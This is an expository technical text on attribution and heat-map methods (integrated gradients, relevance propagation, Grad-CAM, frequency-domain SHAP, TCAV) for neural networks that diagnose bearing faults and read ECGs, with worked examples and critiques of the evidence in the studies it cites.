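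The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). A small step dα along the line moves each sample by (x_i − x′_i) dα, so F changes by the sum over all samples of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i × dα. Adding up these changes over the whole line gives F(x) − F(x′), and adding up each sample's terms separately gives its integrated gradient. In practice the software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line, and each point needs its own backward pass.

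Shapley values also add up to the change in the score, but they can divide it differently. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, which are (0, 0) at the reference and (1, 3) in the example being explained. The first input sets the score all along the straight line between these points, so integrated gradients give it a contribution of 1 and the second input 0. Shapley values give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

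The reference input also has to be chosen. For photographs, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a black image and recommends checking that its score is close to zero. The equivalent for vibration is a silent signal, which no running machine produces. A recording of a healthy machine is closer to what an engineer wants to compare with, but its samples do not line up in time with those of the faulty machine. Halfway along the line between the two recordings, the network would therefore receive a blend that no sensor would produce.

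### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, pass back shares of the score instead of slopes. They call these shares relevance, and require the total to stay the same from layer to layer. If unit i has the value a_i and feeds unit k in the next layer with weight w_ik, the basic rule is

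R_i = Σ_k [ a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk ] × R_k

Each unit k divides its relevance R_k among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions to its total input. In an invented network with three input samples, two hidden units and an output score of 4, the output unit divides a relevance of 4 between the hidden units, which then divide their shares among the samples.

1. Hidden unit A contributes 5 to the score and hidden unit B contributes −1, so their relevances are 5 and −1.
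2. Sample 1 supplied 4 of A's total of 5 and sample 2 supplied 1. They receive 4 and 1 from A.
3. Samples 2 and 3 supplied equal parts of B's total, so each receives −0.5 from B.
4. The samples end up with 4, 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 4.

A positive value is evidence for the class, and a negative value is evidence against it. Keeping the total constant does not guarantee a sensible map. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that ignores the signs of the contributions. Such a rule would preserve the total but count every sample as evidence for the diagnosis.

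The basic rule gives extreme values when the inputs' contributions to a unit nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 to a unit whose constant term adds 1.9, so its output is 2. If its relevance is also 2, the inputs receive 2 × 3/0.1 = 60 and 2 × (−2.9)/0.1 = −58. The usual fix is to add a small number to the denominator. With 0.4 added, the inputs receive 12 and −11.6, which are less extreme but sum to only 0.4, so the other 1.6 of the relevance is lost.

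Sundararajan and colleagues also object that relevance depends on how the network computes its score, so two networks that give the same score for every possible input can get different maps. Gradients and integrated gradients do not have this problem.

### Large samples that cancel out

Sarpong and Commey note that in rectifier networks without constant terms, relevance propagation gives the same result as multiplying each sample by the slope of the score at that sample. Integrated gradients from a silent reference also give this result, because doubling the recording doubles the score and the slopes stay the same between silence and the recording. Since the sample values multiply the slopes, a heat map can highlight the impacts even when the classifier relies on a power-supply hum.

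Take a filter with four equal weights of 1. It responds to a hum, which barely changes over four samples, and ignores fast ringing, whose ups and downs cancel. Now add a hum of 0.1 to a burst of 2, −2, 2, −2:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 2.1 | −1.9 | 2.1 | −1.9 | 0.4 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Sample × slope | 2.1 | −1.9 | 2.1 | −1.9 | 0.4 |

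The filter's response of 0.4 comes entirely from the hum, since the burst adds up to zero. But the individual scores in the burst are about 20 times the size of the hum, so a map of their size would colour the burst brightly and leave the quiet stretches pale. An engineer who added up the scores over the whole burst would find that they cancel. The plain gradient colours all four samples alike, which is right for this filter, but it would do the same if the recording had no hum.

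### Grad-CAM and its coarse cells

The most common heat map in fault diagnosis stops before it reaches the samples. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, describes class activation maps and their variants as the mainstream way of explaining fault-diagnosis networks. The best-known variant is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It uses the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer, which still keep track of position but respond to more complex patterns than the early layers do. The software first averages the slope of the class score over all Z positions in each feature map, then adds up the maps with these averages as weights:

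α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i ∂S_c/∂A^k_i

L_i = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_i)

Suppose a 0.2-second input produces two feature maps of four cells each, (0, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), and the averaged slopes are 0.5 and −0.3.

| | 0–50 ms | 50–100 ms | 100–150 ms | 150–200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × first map | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 × second map | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Sum | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
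| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The last step replaces negative sums with zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues want only the regions that favour the class. They found that without this step the maps sometimes also highlight other things. However, the map then no longer shows that three of the four cells counted against the diagnosis.

Each of the map's four cells covers 50 milliseconds. Impacts from the 90 Hz outer-ring fault come 11.1 milliseconds apart, so each cell contains 4.5 of them on average. An inner-ring fault at 135 Hz produces 6.75 per cell, and the two maps could look identical. The map would need at least two cells per impact, or 36 cells, to show the gaps between impacts at 90 Hz. Software usually stretches the map to the length of the signal by interpolation, which makes it look smooth but adds no detail.

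The network may still have detected the spacing in its deeper layers, and the 2 in the first feature map might be its response to blows 11 milliseconds apart. Grad-CAM's heat map doesn't show which feature map responded, because Grad-CAM adds the maps together. According to the review, class activation maps can link a decision to periodic impulses and characteristic frequencies. On a raw signal, this is possible only if the last layer has enough cells.

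In a time-frequency image, with time along one side and frequency along the other, a blow appears as a short streak at the frequencies where the machine rings. A heat map of the image can show roughly which frequency band this is, which an engineer needs to know for the first step of envelope analysis. But the map may still be too coarse to separate the blows in time. The last layer of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used has 14 by 14 cells, so if an image covers 0.2 seconds, each cell spans 14 milliseconds, longer than the gap between blows.

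*FaultGPT* (2025), a question-answering system for bearing faults, uses Grad-CAM maps of such images for inner-ring and outer-ring faults during training to direct part of the system towards the marked regions. If the network that produced the maps relied on a hum, this training would pass the error on to FaultGPT.

### Where position is informative

A coarse heat map is more useful for a chest X-ray than for a skin image or a bearing recording, because the position of a finding is part of the diagnosis. A chest X-ray is about 40 centimetres wide, so if the map is 14 cells wide, each cell spans about 3 centimetres. Fluid at the base of a lung or an enlarged heart covers several cells, and the map can show which lung is affected, though it cannot outline a nodule one centimetre across. In a close-up of skin, the lesion often fills much of the picture. A bearing recording starts at an arbitrary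 moment and the crack is present throughout, so which cell lights up doesn't matter to the engineer.

Radiologists can check a heat map of a chest X-ray by outlining the findings themselves. The CheXlocalize test set contains 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients, with radiologists' outlines for ten kinds of finding, including fluid around the lungs, collapsed lung and medical devices. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) trained a standard CNN on 223,414 other X-rays, using labels but no outlines. They tested its heat maps mainly by hit rate, the share of cases in which the hottest point of the map falls inside the outline. The network reached an AUROC of 0.908, but its Grad-CAM maps had a mean hit rate of only 0.376. Their own network, which classifies 64 patches of the image separately and averages the results, had nearly the same AUROC and a hit rate of 0.485.

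A miss has at least two explanations. The map may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network relies on something outside the outline. Wienholt and colleagues mention networks that responded to the "L" and "R" markers on X-rays, and a faithful map of such a network would miss. They add that a hit can also mislead if the network relied on something else. Context can also be legitimate evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients marked both a cabbage butterfly in a photograph and the leaf it was sitting on.

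A high score can also result from a lenient test. Clinicians judged that 95 of 100 Grad-CAM maps for *PulmoX-Net*, another chest X-ray network, matched the expected region, but partial matches counted and all 100 maps came from correctly classified images.

Engineers can make position informative by changing the input, for example to a frequency spectrum. *Integrated Explainable Diagnosis of Gear Wear Faults Based on Dynamic Modeling* uses a CNN whose input is the spectrum of one second of gear vibration, with 25,600 points spaced 1 Hz apart. The researchers recorded healthy, lightly worn and moderately worn gears at four speeds. The CNN correctly identified 95.9% of the healthy samples and 99.5% of the faulty ones. Grad-CAM maps of four randomly chosen samples from worn gears mainly marked the range from four to eight times the meshing frequency, the rate at which teeth come into contact.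 For a driving gear with 29 teeth at 1,500 rpm, the meshing frequency is 725 Hz, so the marked range is 2,900 to 5,800 Hz. A physical model of the gears had predicted that wear would raise the peaks in this range.

This agreement is better evidence than an expert's impression of a heat map, because the prediction came from a calculation that did not involve the network. But there are only four maps, and the band is too wide to show whether the network responds to the meshing peaks or to something between them. The accuracy is probably overstated, because the one-second samples overlapped by half and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing.

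Position is also informative when the input has a row for each sensor. *LiteInception* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses faults in light aircraft from 15 sensor channels with 2,048 time steps each, and detects faults with 81.92% accuracy. It combines four methods to show the maintenance crew which sensor and which part of the flight to look at: plain gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion, which covers up part of the input and measures the change in the score. The paper uses four methods because most earlier studies relied on one, but agreement among them is a weaker check than it seems because three of the four are based on gradients.

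### Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome

Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2026) chose the network in *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals* partly because it would allow heat maps. In Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra pathway between the upper and lower chambers of the heart lets the electrical signal reach the ventricles early. On the ECG this often shows up as a delta wave, a slurred start to the QRS complex. Doctors can destroy the pathway with a catheter, and knowing its location beforehand helps.

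Real recordings with a known pathway are scarce, so the team used 8,842 simulated ECGs from a computer model of one healthy person's heart, each with a pathway in one of 24 regions. The input was a 200-step stretch around the QRS complex in all 12 leads. They tried three ways of feeding it to a CNN:

| Input | Accuracy | Scores in the Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|
| 12 leads joined end to end | 91.98% | Fewer than one per time step, because the filters skip steps |
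| 12 parallel channels | 95.48% | One per time step, with no separate scores for the leads |
| An image of 200 steps by 12 leads | 94.12% | One for each time step in each lead |

They kept the third network because its maps distinguish the leads, although its accuracy was 1.4 points lower. Its accuracy was 89.20% and 87.09% in two stricter tests, run after removing training cases whose pathways lay close to those in the test set. All the training and test cases still came from the same simulated heart.

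The team compared Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that also drops negative slopes at every rectifier during the backward pass. Its maps are sharp but differ little between classes. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the "cat" and "dog" maps are almost the same. Multiplying the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps point by point gives Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the detail of the first with the class-specific regions of the second. For the ECGs, Grad-CAM marked broad areas across many leads, guided backpropagation highlighted particular leads, and Guided Grad-CAM gave the narrowest marks.

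All three methods marked the QRS complex and the delta wave, which is unsurprising because the input had been cut to little more than that part of the beat. The differences between leads are more informative. Chest lead V2 had the highest total Guided Grad-CAM score for pathways on both sides of the heart. An earlier study of the same simulated data, without a neural network, also found that V2 changes most with the position of the pathway. Ragonesi and colleagues caution that this may reflect how the one heart in the simulations lies in the chest and where the electrodes were.

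Some maps contradicted the diagnostic rules. They gave little weight to the delta wave, which doctors rely on, in the leads that view the heart from below, and marked notches in the QRS complex that doctors do not usually consider diagnostic. The network had classified these cases correctly, so the maps may point to signs missing from the rules, or they may misrepresent how the network reached its diagnosis. A cardiologist who specialises in the syndrome reviewed the results independently, but is also a co-author of the study. The team looked only at maps of correctly classified ECGs, so the study does not show whether a doctor could recognise a wrong diagnosis from its map.

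### Where, but not what

Even a faithful map with one score per sample shows only which parts of the signal influenced the network's output. *Deep learning augmented ECG analysis to identify biomarker-defined myocardial injury* (Chaudhari, Mayfield and colleagues, 2023) describes a CNN trained on ECGs from 32,479 patients to predict raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The CNN reached an AUROC of 0.783. Guided backpropagation maps for three patients with raised troponin mainly marked the ST segments and T waves.

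A doctor would want to know which feature of the T wave mattered. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* lists T-wave abnormalities and the QT interval, the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, as separate things that clinicians check. A tall, pointed T wave can mean too much potassium in the blood, an inverted one can mean that the heart muscle is short of oxygen, and a late one lengthens the QT interval, which can be an effect of some drugs. The heat map could show the same coloured patch over the T wave in all three cases. If the network measures the QT interval, the map might also highlight the start of the QRS complex, but it would not show that the two highlights are related.

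Drawing the map can remove more information. Chaudhari and colleagues set negative values to zero and rescaled each map separately to run from 0 to 1. The strongest point in every map therefore has the same colour, so an ECG with weak evidence can look as convincing as one with strong evidence.

A highlighted burst in a vibration signal is as ambiguous as a highlighted T wave, because the network may have responded to the burst's height, its frequency or the time since the previous burst.

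## Explanations in the frequencies engineers read

A heat map of the envelope spectrum would show an engineer whether a network responds to the 90 impacts per second caused by an outer-ring fault. But these networks take signal samples as input, and a heat map from a new network trained on spectra would explain that network instead of the one in use.

### Why scores on samples hide a frequency

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a tiny CNN by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It classifies by frequency alone. One filter passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other passes higher ones. After each filter, a rectifier keeps the positive half of the wave and the network averages the result. If the input is a wave of amplitude a and a filter multiplies it by b, this average is ab/π.

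Integrated gradients over the samples mark points at regular intervals along the wave, which does not show that frequency decided the class. Computing them over the frequencies instead assigns the whole score to the wave's own frequency and zero to the others.

Taking the Fourier transform of a finished heat map is no substitute for computing the explanation in the frequency domain. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025) point out in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* that covering up a few samples hardly changes a long wave. A heat map made by covering a few samples at a time therefore contains little trace of the wave, and transforming the map cannot recover it.

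### An inverse transform in front of the network

Decker and colleagues solve the problem by adding a step in front of the trained network f:

1. Split the signal x into a readable part z and a remainder r, which together contain enough to rebuild x exactly.
2. Write down the inverse, the calculation that rebuilds x from z and r.
3. Attach the inverse to the network's input. The combined network takes z and r, rebuilds x and computes the same score as before.
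4. Hold r fixed and apply any attribution method to z.

For bearings, z is the envelope spectrum. A vibration signal equals its envelope times a fast oscillation, x(t) = E(t) cos θ(t), where θ is the phase of the ringing. The readable part is the Fourier transform of E, the remainder is θ, and the inverse is

x = F⁻¹(z) cos θ

With θ fixed, each sample of x is a weighted sum of the values in z. The added step therefore works like one more network layer with fixed weights, and both SHAP and integrated gradients can handle it without changes.

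An invented signal rings at 3,000 Hz and has the envelope 1 + 0.8 cos(2π · 90t). Its envelope spectrum has a component of 1 at 0 Hz and a component of 0.8 at 90 Hz. Setting the 90 Hz component to zero and rebuilding the signal gives a steady 3,000 Hz tone without impacts. If this lowers the network's score for "outer-ring fault" from 4 to 1, the 90 Hz component accounts for 3 points of the score. Changing a single sample of the signal could not test the effect of that component.

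### The share that falls on the fault frequency

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, object that an attribution map comes with no theoretical value to check it against, so an expert has to judge it by eye. On a frequency axis, however, the bearing's geometry supplies such a value. Decker and colleagues use it to compute how much of the attribution falls on the BPFO and its multiples:

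share = Σ |φ_i| over the fault frequencies / Σ |φ_i| over all frequencies

They also compute a signal-to-noise ratio, which is 10 log₁₀ of the sum of squared scores at the fault frequencies divided by the sum of squared scores elsewhere. For example, if the scores are 3 and 1 at the fault frequencies of 90 and 180 Hz, 1 at zero and −1 at 50 Hz, the fault frequencies' share of the absolute scores is 4/6, or 67%, and the ratio is 10 log₁₀(10/2), or about 7 decibels.

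They count the BPFO and ten harmonics, each with the 2% margin for slip. For their quarter-second signals at 1,500 rpm, these bands cover about 50 of the 8,001 points in the spectrum. If a network's scores were spread evenly, about 0.6% would fall on these points, so even 10% would be a strong concentration.

### Training on artificial faults, testing on real ones

The Paderborn experiment used six healthy bearings, six with artificial damage to the outer ring and five with outer-ring damage from accelerated wear. Decker and colleagues trained three networks on 10,950 signals from the healthy and artificially damaged bearings at 1,500 rpm. The networks were a CNN, a fully connected network without filters, and an LSTM, which processes a signal in order and keeps a memory of earlier parts. The first test used 4,059 signals from the real faults. The second used 3,070 signals from healthy bearings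 and real faults at 900 rpm, a speed not used in training. The baseline was the simple threshold rule based on envelope analysis.

In the table, the first number is precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and the second is recall, the share of faults that set off an alarm.

| Classifier | Artificial faults, 1,500 rpm (training) | Real faults | Real faults, 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.992 / 0.999 | 0.988 / 0.956 | 0.994 / 0.581 |
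| LSTM | 0.995 / 0.993 | 0.991 / 0.814 | 0.996 / 0.524 |
| Fully connected | 0.980 / 0.996 | 0.958 / 0.639 | 0.487 / 0.462 |
| Envelope baseline | 0.949 / 0.815 | 0.701 / 0.751 | 0.657 / 0.844 |

The CNN handled the change from artificial to real damage well, but missed 42% of the faults at 900 rpm. The baseline's recall rose to 0.844 at that speed, but its threshold was chosen separately for each data set to give the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A plant could not do this without already knowing which bearings were faulty. Even with this advantage, the baseline's F1 score at 900 rpm was 0.74, against 0.73 for the CNN.

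*When Does Domain Adaptation Help on Physical Vibration Sensors?* (Nagaswetha and Pathak, 2026), which uses the same collection, suggests why the lower speed causes trouble. The Paderborn bearing's BPFO is 3.05 times the shaft rate, so it falls from 76 Hz at 1,500 rpm to 46 Hz at 900 rpm. Nagaswetha and Pathak trained networks on envelopes recorded at 1,500 rpm and tested them at 900 rpm on bearings left out of training. One network, which computes directly on frequency components, reached an accuracy of 0.36 on three classes, close to chance. It labelled nearly everything healthy and caught only 3% of outer-ring faults and 4% of inner-ring faults.

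Resampling by shaft angle, which keeps the fault peaks in place, raised its accuracy to 0.61. Using unlabelled recordings from 900 rpm to bring the learned features at the two speeds closer together gave an accuracy of 0.95 with the resampled signals and 0.71 with the originals. The CNN stayed near chance either way (0.38 and 0.43), so the moving peaks are not the whole explanation.

A network's attributions can therefore match the frequencies an engineer checks at one speed, even though the network fails at another. A network that relies on the peak at 76 Hz appears correct at 1,500 rpm, but it misses the same crack when a lower speed moves the peak to 46 Hz. The engineer and the baseline rule both recalculate the BPFO for the new speed.

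### Whether agreement with engineers predicts performance

Decker and colleagues measured how well each network's attributions agreed with the expert frequencies on 200 signals from the training data and 200 from the 900 rpm data. They computed the attributions with integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, sampled Shapley values and LIME. They divided the training faults into those the baseline rule detected and those it missed. On the detected faults, the CNN's attributions agreed best, followed by the LSTM's and then the fully connected network's. Performance on the real faults followed the same order. For one real fault, the CNN relied mainly on the peak at the BPFO, while the fully connected network missed the fault and its attributions fell on several unrelated peaks.

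They conclude from this that agreement can help an engineer choose between networks that look equally good in training. The evidence is thin, since three networks can come in only six orders, and a measure unrelated to performance would give the right order a sixth of the time. The training F1 scores also rank the networks in this order, though by small margins, with 0.995 for the CNN, 0.994 for the LSTM and 0.988 for the fully connected network.

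All three networks had much higher agreement on detectable faults than on undetectable ones, partly because of how "detectable" is defined. Detectable faults are those with a lot of energy at the BPFO, and integrated gradients and SHAP tend to give larger scores to larger components.

The measurements at 900 rpm cover only signals that the network had labelled faulty, so they leave out the faults it missed, which were the main failure at that speed. The points in the spectrum of a quarter-second signal are also 4 Hz apart, at 44 Hz and 48 Hz, for example. A 2% margin around the main fault peak at 46 Hz contains neither point, so the peak did not count towards agreement unless the software rounded to the nearest point. This may be one reason why agreement was low for every network at 900 rpm.

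Low agreement is also hard to interpret when the diagnosis is right. The CNN caught almost all the training faults, including the 18.5% that the baseline missed, and its attributions for those mostly fell outside the fault frequencies. It may have used a real sign of damage that envelope analysis overlooks, such as a change in the ringing itself, or it may have recognised the six damaged bearings it was trained on. Its recall of 0.956 on other damaged bearings counts against its having recognised those six. But Decker and colleagues do not describe keeping any healthy bearings out of training, so the CNN could have learned to recognise the healthy ones and flag everything else.

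Tests on images have not found a dependable link between how closely a network's heat map matches an expert's outline and how well the network performs when the data change. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks on medical images in which the disease was correlated with the hospital or the camera view, then changed that correlation in the test data. They tried several ways of making a network ignore everything outside the region an expert had outlined, and these improved performance on the changed data. On artificial images of crosses, the networks whose heat maps overlapped most with the outlines also performed best. On the medical images there was no strong relationship between overlap and performance, so a network could improve without its heat map matching the expert's outline more closely.

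Showing that a score can rank networks takes many more than three of them. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 image classifiers, which differed in architecture and training method, by how well they would do on a style of image left out of training. To compute their score, which uses no expert knowledge, they find the connections inside the network that produce each class label, and check whether these stay the same across image styles and differ between classes. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual one, against 0.58 for the best of three standard measures that compare the networks' internal activity. Nobody has reported a test of this size with attributions to fault frequencies.

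### Carrier and modulation frequency together

Engineers call the frequency at which a machine rings the carrier frequency, and the rate of the blows that make it ring the modulation frequency. The envelope spectrum shows only the modulation frequency. *CS-SHAP*, by Chen and colleagues, attributes a diagnosis to both frequencies at once, because two faults can share either one. In the Case Western data, an inner-ring fault and a ball fault both make the machine ring at around 3.3 to 3.5 kHz. An outer-ring fault also makes it ring in two bands, near 2.87 and 3.4 kHz, with the same 107.55 blows a second, so an envelope attribution cannot show which band the network used.

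The method starts by turning the signal into a map with one axis for each frequency:

1. Cut the signal into short overlapping windows and compute the spectrum of each. This gives a strength and a phase for every frequency band at every moment.
2. Square the strengths, to get the energy in each band over time.
3. Take the Fourier transform of each band's energy over time. The result shows how often the energy in that band rises and falls.

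An outer-ring fault that makes a machine ring at 3,000 Hz appears as a spot at carrier 3,000 Hz and modulation 90 Hz. A steady hum appears at carrier 50 Hz and modulation zero. The phases from step 1 are the remainder that stays fixed, and SHAP then scores the points on the map. Chen and colleagues compared the result with SHAP on each frequency separately, using a CNN with raw signals as input:

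| Data | Classes | Test accuracy | One frequency at a time | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated impacts in noise | Healthy, two faults | 99.98% | Each version shows half of the rule that defines the classes | Matches the rule, with no credit for a component common to all classes |
| Case Western bearings | Healthy, inner-ring, ball, outer-ring | 100% | Positive and negative scores mixed near 3.3 kHz | Separates the inner-ring and ball components, and favours the 3.4 kHz band for the outer-ring fault |
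| Helical gearbox | Healthy, wear, pitting, tooth crack | 100% | Positive and negative scores mixed at twice the meshing frequency | Consistent signs: for wear and against pitting |

The simulation is the strongest evidence because the experimenters defined the faults themselves. One fault always rings at 2.5 kHz with 100 impacts a second, and the other at 3.5 kHz with 125. Much of the score for a healthy signal came from the absence of these two components, which a heat map of bursts could not show.

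For the other two data sets, the team decided which components characterised each class before comparing the maps with them by eye, usually for one recording per class. They acknowledge that this depends on human judgement. They also added noise to one outer-ring recording until the network gave the right class a probability of only 34%, and the two expected spots were fainter but still visible.

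One map casts doubt on the classifier. A steady tone at 360 Hz contributed to the "healthy" label in the Case Western data. The paper explains this frequency as 12 rolling elements times the 30 Hz shaft rate. But the BPFO and BPFI add up to the number of balls times the shaft rate, and the paper's values, 107.55 and 162.45 Hz, add up to 270 Hz. The bearing therefore has nine balls, and 360 Hz is not one of its frequencies. It is six times the 60 Hz American mains frequency, so the tone may come from the motor. The dataset has only one healthy recording for each load, as Nagaswetha and Pathak note, so the network may have learned a peculiarity of that recording.

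A map with two axes has many more points than a signal has samples, which makes SHAP slow. In *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) group neighbouring points into patches and measure only the effect of removing each patch from the full signal and the effect of adding it to a reference. The number of calculations then grows in proportion to the number of patches instead of doubling with each one. With two patches, the average of the two effects is exactly the Shapley value. With more, the method leaves out each patch's effect when only some of the other patches are present.

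### What each transform leaves out

An attribution can give credit only to the part of the signal that the transform makes readable. *SHEP* lists what stays fixed in each case:

| Attribution to | Readable part | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency spectrum | Strength of each frequency | Phase of each frequency |
| Envelope spectrum | Strength of each repetition rate | Phase of the ringing, average height of the envelope, phase of each repetition rate |
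| Time-frequency image | Energy in each band at each moment | Phases |
| Carrier and modulation map | Repetition rates in each band | Phases of the windows and of the repetition rates |

These omissions can conceal a shortcut. If a recording contains only a 50 Hz hum, its envelope is constant and only the phase contains the 50 Hz. For a network that responds to the hum, the envelope attributions would still add up to the network's score, but they would be assigned to the envelope's average height, at zero hertz. An ordinary frequency spectrum would show the hum at 50 Hz.

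Changing the readable part while the rest stays fixed can also create odd signals. In the invented example with the envelope 1 + 0.8 cos(2π · 90t), removing the average leaves 0.8 cos(2π · 90t), which is negative half the time. Each negative half-wave becomes another hump in the outline of the rebuilt signal, so the network receives a signal with 180 blows a second instead of 90. Decker and colleagues let the average change, while the *SHEP* version avoids this problem by keeping the average fixed.

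Kechris and colleagues generalise integrated gradients to any invertible, differentiable transform, and treat the choice of transform as part of the question. They used frequencies to explain a network that estimates heart rate from a wristband's optical sensor. When the estimate was off by less than one beat a minute, the attribution fell on the heart-rate frequency and twice that frequency. When it was off by 27 beats, the attribution fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart, such as those that arm movements can add. They warn that a poor choice of transform can give a clean-looking but misleading map, and the method cannot detect this.

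### Two maps of one decision

Attributions over time and over frequency can point to different causes of the same diagnosis. Suppose a network adds 2 points to the score for a burst that lasts 64 samples and 2 points for a hum that lasts the whole 16,000-sample signal. In the time map, each sample of the burst gets about 0.03 and each sample of the hum about 0.0001, so only the burst is visible. In the frequency map, the hum stands out as one tall peak because the burst is spread thinly over many frequencies.

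Rezaei and colleagues detect such cases with the uncertainty principle, a theorem about signals and their Fourier transforms. If a signal of N samples is non-zero at N_t samples and its spectrum is non-zero at N_f frequencies, then N_t × N_f is at least N. In a signal of 16,000 samples, a feature confined to 20 samples must therefore spread over at least 800 frequencies. If the time map marks 20 samples and the frequency map marks ten frequencies, the two maps cannot describe the same feature. Attributions are rarely exactly zero, so the test uses a version of the theorem that allows for small non-zero values.

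They applied the test to five kinds of network and seven attribution methods, on data that included heart signals, road traffic and share prices but nothing from bearings. LIME failed almost everywhere because it keeps only a few inputs by design, while the plain gradient never failed. For the other methods, the results depended on the data. With a deep CNN that forecast road traffic, the maps were incompatible in 40% to 88% of cases, compared with 1% or less for the same kind of CNN on ECGs. Two maps can pass the test and still disagree, so these figures are minimums.

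One of the incompatible cases came from a network that distinguished adults from newborns by their heart and breathing signals. The time map marked an unusual shape in the signal, while the frequency map marked the zero-hertz component, which is the signal's average value. The recordings had not been rescaled to a common average, and the two groups' averages differed considerably. An engineer or doctor who saw only the time map would not have known that the network was using this difference.

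## Explanations by named concept and by altered signal

A heat map marks part of a signal, over time or frequency, but the engineer or doctor must still work out what about that part mattered. Two other methods give a more specific answer. An engineer can name a property, such as 90 impacts a second, and measure whether the network's score changes with it. Or software can alter the signal until the diagnosis changes, and show what it altered.

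### Testing a network for a named concept

A concept, in this sense, is any property that an expert can name and illustrate with examples. The best-known method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), dates from 2018. Its inventors used it to ask, for instance, whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. For a bearing network the steps are:

1. Collect signals that have the concept and signals that lack it.
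2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations, the learned features that one chosen layer produces.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the signals with the concept, is the concept activation vector.
4. Take real recordings of one class, such as outer-ring faults. For each, compute how the class score changes when the activations move a small step along the vector. The TCAV score is the share of recordings whose class score rises.
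5. Repeat the procedure with randomly chosen signals in place of the concept examples, and check that the concept's TCAV score differs from the random ones.

Suppose the layer has only two learned features and the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6). For one recording, the outer-ring score rises by 2 per unit of the first feature and falls by 1 per unit of the second. Along the concept vector, the score rises by 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 per unit. This is positive, so the recording counts towards the TCAV score.

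The last step matters because a real layer has hundreds of features or more. With so many, a linear classifier can separate almost any two small sets of signals, so the method produces a vector even for a concept that plays no part in the diagnosis.

### Simulated impacts as concepts

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023) uses simulated signals because, unlike photographs of stripes, nobody has a collection of recordings that differ only in how often something strikes a bearing. Each simulated impact produces a decaying ringing, e^(−t/τ) cos(2πf_res t), where f_res is the ringing frequency and τ sets how fast it fades. In the signals with the concept, the impacts arrive at the BPFO or BPFI, while the ringing frequency, strength, decay, noise and starting time vary. In the signals without it, the impact rate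 varies too, so the rate is the only consistent difference between the sets.

They trained four convolutional networks (LeNet, AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet) and a vision transformer to distinguish healthy bearings from those with inner-ring and outer-ring faults. They used the Case Western data and the Paderborn data, which they split into separate data sets for artificial damage and damage from wear. For each shaft speed and fault type, they computed TCAV scores on 100 real recordings and averaged them over ten new sets of simulated signals.

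Decker and colleagues checked faithfulness by testing whether the linear classifier from step 3 could separate simulated signals it had not seen. If it cannot, the vector does not represent the concept. Only DenseNet and ResNet passed this test on every data set. The researchers suggest that skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, may help. But vision transformers also have skip connections, and theirs did not pass consistently. All five networks were accurate on the Case Western data, so a network can be accurate without an easily separable concept of impact rate.

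Passing the check shows that the layer contains information about the impact rate, not that the network uses it. The TCAV scores address the second question, and they differed by data set:

- On Case Western, DenseNet scored higher than ResNet for every speed and fault type, although the two had nearly the same test accuracy. Decker and colleagues conclude that an engineer should prefer DenseNet.
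- On Paderborn's artificial damage, the scores of both networks were mostly around 50% or well below it, so the networks apparently relied on other patterns.
- On Paderborn's wear damage, DenseNet scored about 80% for outer-ring faults and much less for inner-ring faults. It also recognised 89% of the outer-ring signals but only 60% of the inner-ring ones.

The last result is the most useful because it links a low concept score to a weakness that an engineer would want to fix. With only two fault types, however, the scores would fall in the right order half the time by chance. Supporting the advice to prefer DenseNet would require a test on new bearings, which the study does not include.

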